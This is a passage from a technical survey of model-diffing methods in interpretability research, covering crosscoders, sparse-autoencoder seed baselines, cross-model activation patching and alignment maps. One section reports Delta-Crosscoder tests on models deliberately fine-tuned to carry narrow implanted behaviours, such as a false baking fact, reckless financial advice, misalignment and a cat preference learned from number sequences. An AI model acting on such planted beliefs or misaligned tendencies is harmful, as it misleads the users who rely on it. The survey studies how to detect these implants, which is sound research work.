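The analyst can check whether each new-only direction resembles an older one. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, no new-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or original-only latent. This rules out near-copies of single old latents, but not mixtures of them. For example, a new-only latent for "blue square" would have a similarity of 0.71 with each of the old latents for "blue" and "square".

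Latents labeled as shared can also change direction substantially between the two models. In the same crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models. The rest fire at the same times in both models, but their directions differ by about 26 degrees or more, and a circuit that reads them may or may not have changed to match.

### Deciding in advance how many latents are new

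BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, ranks ahead of a new-only latent that lowers it by 1 in the fine-tuned model. When Minder and colleagues chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more new-only latents but also more decoupling.

Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this bias by dividing the dictionary before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves some latents for each model and leaves the rest for both. A latent reserved for one model has a direction of exactly zero in the other, so it cannot become shared. In one example, they reserved 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents, or about 6,550. They chose that number before training, so it does not measure how many features the models fail to share.

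Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on synthetic activations with 2,048 known features, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially with small dictionaries, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared features that it had placed in a section reserved for one model. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than raising a false alarm. For an analyst who wants to claim that training built a new mechanism, a false positive is worse than a missed feature.

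Their main experiments also compare models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. The reserved latents revealed interpretable differences, including a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The standard crosscoder found only a single, less exclusive version of the Chinese Communist Party latent. This is useful evidence that reserving latents uncovers real differences, but it does not test claims about what further training added, because neither model is an earlier stage of the other.

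### Looking for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning is harder for a crosscoder because it changes activations only slightly. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models:

L_Δ = ‖(y − x) − Σⱼ f_j (b_j − a_j)‖²

The sum leaves out the latents in a designated shared section, which takes up 20% of the dictionary. The other 80% have to account for the difference, but a latent's two directions can still end up equally long. Kassem and colleagues also have both models respond to the same prompts and run each response through both models, so that the training text contains more of what fine-tuning changed.

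The method was tested on ten models, each of which other researchers had deliberately given a narrow behaviour, such as believing a false fact about baking or giving reckless financial advice. For each model, the test covered the three latents outside the shared section with the most extreme relative norms. It counted as a success if adding or subtracting a latent's direction changed the behaviour and the examples that activated the latent most strongly matched that behaviour.

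| Method | Models with a relevant latent |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | all 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 5: three misaligned Qwen models, the taboo-word model and the cat-preference model |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 4: the same list without the cat-preference model |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the total for k = 200 as four. Doubling the number of active latents from k = 200 to k = 400 made the standard crosscoder lose its latent for the preference for cats that the model had learned from number sequences. An analyst who used only k = 400 could have concluded that training on those sequences left no distinct feature.

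Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On the simpler ratio, every latent outside the shared section scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not report a difference where none existed. This is a good check, but identical models are an easy case, and the test does not show how many latents would stand out after fine-tuning unrelated to the behaviour.

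Kassem and colleagues' tests on the original models are their most relevant evidence on whether fine-tuning rerouted an existing mechanism or created a new one. Adding the baking latent's direction to the original model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. Adding the misalignment latents' directions produced misaligned answers. The later layers could therefore already turn these directions into the behaviour, even though the crosscoder had ranked them among the latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They take the misalignment result to mean that the capability was already present but normally inactive. The cat latent had a broader effect in the original model than in the fine-tuned one, increasing talk of dogs and dolphins as well as cats.

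### What a count of new features depends on

The number of new-only latents can vary widely for the same pair of models. Comparing Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 3,176 with the original penalty and 134 with BatchTopK, though they tuned both crosscoders to about 100 active latents per token. Another team trained a crosscoder on the same layer with the original penalty and 16,384 latents, and found 265 new-only ones. Part of the gap between 265 and 3,176 may come from that team's training text, which left out the chat formatting on which many of the new latents fire.

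The count from latent scaling also depends on the cut-off. When Minder and colleagues used latent scaling instead of the relative norm to count BatchTopK latents, 301 passed with a cut-off of 0.2 and 3,269 with a cut-off of 0.8. A statement such as "fine-tuning added 134 features" therefore describes one crosscoder with one set of cut-offs. A claim about a particular latent is easier to defend, because the analyst can test that latent's direction in the original model.

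### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Researchers have used these methods to study what reasoning training adds, and have reached conflicting conclusions. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the base models Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B separately by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, using the same data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 78.5% to 51.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it from 78.5% to 89.5%.

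They trained a crosscoder for each pair of models, and another on the base model and both of its descendants together. The models shared most latents. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning quickly adds many specialised features, while reinforcement learning makes smaller changes and largely preserves the base model's representations.

The three-model crosscoder's loss uses the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so it gives the same penalty to one latent for a feature that all three models share as to a latent for two of them plus a separate one for the third. Shrinkage could also inflate the contrast between training methods, because a method that amplifies old features more strongly would seem to create more new ones. The finding that supervised fine-tuning changes the representations more may well be right, but the number of specialised latents does not show how many features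 are new.

Shi, Han and colleagues also looked for the features behind the gains, using problems that the model solved after reinforcement learning but not before. They kept the latents that were more active in the trained model on every task. Switching these off reduced the trained model's performance on other tasks, and amplifying them improved the base model. This improvement suggests that the base model could already use these features and that reinforcement learning strengthened them.

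*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reaches the opposite conclusion about supervised fine-tuning. This crosscoder study concludes that training on worked reasoning repurposes some features the base model already had and suppresses others. The main evidence comes from an experiment that blocked training updates to one group of features at a time. The model failed to learn to reason when updates to the shared features were blocked, but it still learned when updates to the original-only features were blocked. Learning to reason therefore depended on changing shared features, which is stronger evidence for reuse than a count of features would be, though new features may also have contributed.

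The Qwen row in the table of surviving latents is the clearest result for reinforcement learning. The starting model had already learned to reason by distillation before Nvidia gave it an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. The BatchTopK crosscoder, trained on 50 million tokens of chat and 50 million of reasoning, found no new-only latents. This agrees with Shi, Han and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mostly preserves features. But the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents makes a count of zero more likely, and 22 latents had a scaling ratio below 0.6.

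*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives another reason why a crosscoder might find little difference between a base model and a reasoning model. It proposes that reasoning models learn when to use operations the base model already has, such as checking a result or backtracking. A rule that coordinates many operations over a long solution may not correspond to any single latent. The paper therefore builds the difference between the models out of interpretable parts and measures how much of the reasoning model's performance those parts recover.

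### New computations that read old features

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, describe the change in computation instead of the activations. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had distilled from a stronger reasoning model. At each of the 28 layers, they kept the original MLP block and trained a sparse adapter T to supply what it lacked:

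MLP_original(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_fine-tuned(x)

The adapters have 8,192 latents per layer, about 229,000 in all, and every one counts as new by construction. But a latent may not perform a new kind of computation. If training had only doubled an old neuron's output, the adapter would need a latent that copied that neuron, and the copy would count as new. Hu and colleagues also point out that the representations a latent takes as input may already exist in the original model.

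They used a language model to classify a sample of the latents and found that only 8.6% were related to reasoning. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and about 48% looked like general language features. They suggest that much of the training's effect was added subject knowledge.

Hu and colleagues then traced how the model comes to write "wait" before reconsidering an answer. Two groups of latents, 5,623 in total, were responsible. One group promotes words of hesitation, and the other fires on formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing both groups cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. A model with the fine-tuned attention layers but the original MLP blocks almost never wrote "wait". Adding only the formatting latents to this model raised the frequency to 0.2, adding only the hesitation latents raised it to 1.5, and adding both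 raised it to 8.2.

In the examples Hu and colleagues traced, the hesitation latents took little input from other adapter latents apart from the formatting group. The rest of their input came from the token embeddings through the original model's layers, so Hu and colleagues infer that these latents rely mainly on representations the original model already had. They found no latents for checking the answer or expressing doubt about it. Like the output neuron in the blue-square network, the hesitation latents are new computations that take mostly old features as input, so an analyst could report either rerouting or a new mechanism, depending on whether they treat features or computations as the circuit's units.

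## Checking the verdict against random variation and by intervention

Two SAEs trained on the same network can give different descriptions of it, because SAEs start from random weights and may learn different directions. Before attributing a difference to the network's training, an analyst needs to know how much of it would have appeared even if the network had not changed. Interventions can then test whether the rest of the difference affects behaviour as the verdict implies.

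### How much two dictionaries of one network differ

The analyst can get a baseline by training two SAEs on the same frozen model with different random seeds, as Paulo and Belrose did. They paired the two SAEs' latents one to one, maximising the total cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

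Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) averaged the similarities of the paired decoder directions instead of setting a threshold.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | Agreement between seeds |
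|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | 42% of latents shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 30% of latents shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | a latent reappears in 75% of the other dictionaries, on average |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | average similarity of 0.80 |

Agreement varies widely between latents. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. With longer training, this unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Song and colleagues found that the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common. They chose each SAE's settings to maximize agreement, so SAEs tuned for something else would probably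 agree less.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues found the best agreement with TopK SAEs, but the other two teams found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable. In GPT-2, 81% of the ReLU latents reappeared almost every time, though that SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average agreement and may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

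The amount of training data also affects how many latents two dictionaries share. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%, although reconstruction was already close. In two of the three example pairs printed in the paper, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random values. If so, these figures may overstate the overlap between dictionaries that start from different values.

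Analysts often have less data for the second dictionary than for the first, as Galichin and colleagues did. That difference alone could leave many latents without a match.

A clear label does not show that an unmatched latent is new. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when the latent fired. Its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was about 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents reappeared from seed to seed, yet many received high scores for their automatic descriptions.

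Disagreement between dictionaries also doesn't show that either is wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic activations made from 80 known features. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two such dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77 because their spare latents differed.

### Subtracting the baseline

Suppose an analyst trains one dictionary of 32,768 latents on a model before further training and another after it, and finds that 65% of the later latents have no match. If the baseline is Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42% shared, different seeds alone would leave 58% unmatched. The analyst can then attribute only the other 7 percentage points to the further training. That is about 2,300 of the 21,300 unmatched latents, and the analyst can't tell from this comparison which ones they are.

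The excess can understate the change, because some of the latents that training affected would have lacked a match anyway. If training replaced a share s of the latents and the rest still matched at the usual rate, then

0.42 × (1 − s) = 0.35

and s is one sixth, or about 5,500 latents. This assumes that the replaced latents were as stable as the others. If they were mostly rare ones, which match less often to begin with, the true share would be larger.

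A single baseline pair doesn't show how much the result varies between seeds. If pairs of seeds leave between 56% and 60% of features unmatched, 59% after fine-tuning is not evidence of change. The baseline must also match the comparison in every other setting, including the amount and type of text. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. When both dictionaries in a comparison share a seed, a baseline with different seeds overstates the random variation, so varying the sample of text instead would be fairer.

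Training several dictionaries on each model makes it possible to test individual latents. Suppose the analyst trains five on each and picks a latent from one of the new model's dictionaries. The latent is a good candidate for a new feature if it reappears in the other four but in none of the old model's five. If nothing has changed and the latent reappears with probability p in any dictionary, the chance of that pattern is

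p⁴(1 − p)⁵

which is never more than about 0.2%. In the GPT-2 experiment, 38% of the 16,384 latents were neither stable nor unstable. At most about 13 of those would show this pattern by chance, and very few of the others would.

An unmatched latent may still be a different mixture of old directions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. In GPT-2, however, the region that unstable latents share has an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's. A random direction would have over half of its squared length inside that region, so finding a latent there is weak evidence that it is a mixture of old directions.

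Circuits of heads and neurons need a baseline, as dictionaries do, because repeated extraction from an unchanged model gives different circuits. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, thousands of explanations fitted equally well.

### Moving activations from one model to the other

An intervention can test the verdict without matching two lists of latents. In ordinary activation patching, the researcher runs one model on two prompts and replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on the other. In cross-model activation patching, the prompt stays the same and the replacement comes from another model. To test where a fine-tuned model's improvement comes from, the researcher puts the output of one of its heads into the original model, lets the later layers run as usual, and measures

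share of gain recovered = (A_patched − A_original) / (A_fine-tuned − A_original)

where A is accuracy. A value of 1 means that the transplanted output gives the original model the whole improvement.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which has become the standard example of fine-tuning that strengthens an existing circuit. They studied how Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it do entity tracking. The prompt places seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". The model has to answer "apple".

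They traced which attention heads affected the answer in Llama-7B and reduced the list to 72 of its 1,024 heads. In each model, they then kept those same 72 heads and all the MLP blocks, and replaced every other head's output with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
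| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. The original circuit therefore works in all four models and accounts for 88% or more of each one's accuracy. But its heads supply only 6 or 7 of the 16 points of accuracy gained through arithmetic training.

When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. About 59% of the heads in these circuits were therefore not in the original. Someone who compared only the heads could easily have reported a new mechanism.

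They concluded that the mechanism was the same because the heads had the same roles. To find the roles, they copied head outputs from one prompt to another and observed how the answer changed. Suppose the outputs come from a prompt that asks about its third box, and they are copied into a prompt that has different objects and labels and asks about its first box. If the heads carry the object, the model should name the object from the other prompt. If they carry its position, the model should name the third object in the prompt it is answering. About 70% of the heads in two middle groups carried position, and a later group used the position to fetch the object. The groups had the same roles in the fine-tuned models, and the added heads shared those roles.

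The cross-model test then showed where the improvement came from. Putting the later group's outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned level. Putting in outputs from the heads that pass the position along also raised accuracy substantially.

The larger of these two effects is less informative. The later heads write the answer itself, so their output would help Llama-7B even if the arithmetic model had computed the answer by a different method. The effect of the heads that pass on the position is better evidence, because Llama-7B's own later heads have to read and use that position. Together with the tests of roles, this is good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses the same method with more heads. Prakash and colleagues point out that they studied only one task, so the result does not show that fine-tuning usually works this way.

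### What later work adds

Wang and colleagues' finding that connections changed faster than components in arithmetic circuits is consistent with this. So is Gupta and colleagues' finding that copying a base model's head weights into its assistant version barely changed how often the assistant followed misleading cues. A result of "no change" is convincing only if the method can detect a change, so they also copied the early layers of a fine-tuned model into the base model, which made the base model follow cues more often.

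They also reproduced the behaviour with a single direction, the average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at one early layer. With this direction added, the base model gave the cued wrong answer on 87% of 120 test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random direction had no such effect. This suggests that the later layers could already follow cues and that fine-tuning changed what reached them. But adding the direction also damaged the model, which answered only 40% of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

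### Why patching needs shared coordinates

If fine-tuning has rotated the whole activation space, patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the original fails even though the two models compute the same thing, because the original model's components still use the old directions. For example, after a 90-degree rotation in the blue-square layer, those components process the activation for "blue" as "square".

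A successful patch is therefore more informative than a failed one. Prakash and colleagues remark that the models could have used quite different subspaces, but their patches succeeded, which is evidence that the models did not. If a patch fails, the analyst can align the two spaces with a rotation fitted on other text and try again.

### When whole heads and single directions disagree

Replacing the whole output of a head transfers everything the head writes, including features that have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Patching one direction is more precise. If h is the model's own activation, h′ the replacement and v a direction of length one, the patched activation is

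h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Patching along a direction v changes only the activation's component along v, but it can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023).

A layer of three units is enough to reproduce it. On input x, its activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

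y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit carries x, but nothing reads it. The second unit affects the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third unit does all the work. Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and patch along v from an input x′. The activation becomes

(x + (x′ − x)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′, exactly as if the network had received x′. The direction seems to control the output completely, although it leaves out the only unit that matters. Replacing the first two units entirely, which covers every direction in their plane, gives (x′, 0, x) and leaves the output at x.

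An analyst can catch this by patching the whole component as well. If patching the single direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the direction probably works through a dormant pathway. The analyst can also check whether the patched activation could occur normally. Here, the patch gives the second unit a value that no input produces.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. This is a fair objection to rejecting every direction with a dormant part, but it doesn't affect the three-unit example, where patching clearly points to the wrong units.

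In comparisons over training, a dormant pathway can itself be a finding, because the network may have begun to use it after further training. Patching a direction into the earlier network can show that a component there could already read the direction, but not that it ever did. Kassem and colleagues' tests on original models have the same limit.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

A more general test of causal roles uses an alignment map, a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The analyst translates an activation, changes one variable, translates back, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the same algorithm passes this test both before and after training, the two networks seem to share a mechanism.

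The intervention test means little if the map can be any function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, some such map will align any network with any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, on a task that requires working out which of two people received something. The maps passed the test with 100% accuracy, although the models could not do the task.

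This is possible because the map can do the computation itself, just as the SAE encoder detected blue squares in a layer that only stored "blue" and "square". An analyst who fits a new flexible map to each model could therefore find the same algorithm in both, regardless of how training changed the model.

The result does not rule out simple maps, and most studies use linear ones, which can do much less computation. But a linear map assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and the intervention test cannot confirm that assumption. Analysts can at least fit the map on one model and apply it unchanged to the other, or allow only a rotation fitted on unrelated text. They can also run the same procedure on a network with random weights to see how much of the success comes from the map.

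### A known function with an invented feature

In a few toy cases, researchers know the right description in advance and can check what a dictionary makes of it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he calls very preliminary, used a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

He trained a transcoder on it. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. With varied inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two latents for each coordinate.

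Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder gained a latent that fired on that input and produced the layer's whole output, while the usual latents for the three coordinates changed direction so that they didn't fire on it. The layer still computed absolute values, for this input as for any other. Sparsity favoured the extra latent for the same reason it favoured the one for "striped blue square".

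So an analyst who fitted one transcoder before such a change in the data and another after it could report that the layer had memorised an input, even though the layer had not changed.

Small changes to the input expose the error. Suppose the memorising latent computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three coordinates. On (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). On (0.9, 1, 1), it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) if no other latent fires, but the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1) because each output depends only on its own input.

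The table of these dependencies is the layer's Jacobian. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorising latent disappeared, although some other latents remained slightly rotated. Researchers can also compute the Jacobian of a layer in a language model, so this check doesn't require knowing the right features. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a language model, because superposition adds small dependencies that a good description should leave out.

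### From addition to subtraction

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied further training on a task with a known algorithm. Their networks add two numbers modulo 31, so that 30 + 2 gives 1. The networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and add the angles. If α and β are the angles of the two numbers, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β  
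cos(α − β) = cos α cos β + sin α sin β

Subtraction needs the same sines and cosines as addition but combines them with a different sign. An addition network retrained to subtract reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs in 640 epochs (passes through the training data), while a network trained from scratch took 1,410. Multiplication does not use these frequencies, and the addition network took 1,800 epochs to learn it, compared with 1,200 for a network trained from scratch. This looks like a clear case of the addition network reusing its old features to subtract.

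The neuron-level results complicate the verdict. Ordinary training concentrates the addition circuit, leaving about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer nearly unused, with very small output weights. Sager and colleagues also trained networks with a modified rule that gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size. These networks used the same algorithm but spread it over almost all the neurons. They took 1,540 epochs to learn subtraction, no faster than starting from scratch.

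The concentrated network learned subtraction faster largely because it recruited idle neurons, which had contributed almost nothing to addition. In a separate set of runs, removing these neurons left its accuracy on addition unchanged but raised the time to learn subtraction from 652 epochs to 1,204.

The network could in principle subtract without those neurons. Because a − b equals a + (31 − b) modulo 31, swapping the input weights for b and 31 − b turns an addition network into a subtraction network with no other change. That solution would be pure rerouting, but the effect of removing the idle neurons suggests that training usually produces a different one.

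The same study shows why an analyst should also look at further training on the same task. When Sager and colleagues switched a finished addition network to the modified rule and kept training it on addition, the circuit spread from the equivalent of about 154 equally used neurons to more than 240 within 300 epochs. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed above 98%. An analyst comparing neurons would have found dozens of new members in the circuit, although the task was the same. The circuit did not spread this way in networks that continued with the ordinary rule.

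The right basis identifies the features that subtraction can share with addition, and the analyst can measure the network's frequencies before and after to check whether they stayed the same. But the basis does not determine whether a recruited neuron counts as a new part. As in the triangle example, that depends on whether the computation was already there, so the analyst has to check whether the neuron's input weights in the addition network already combined the two numbers the way subtraction needs.
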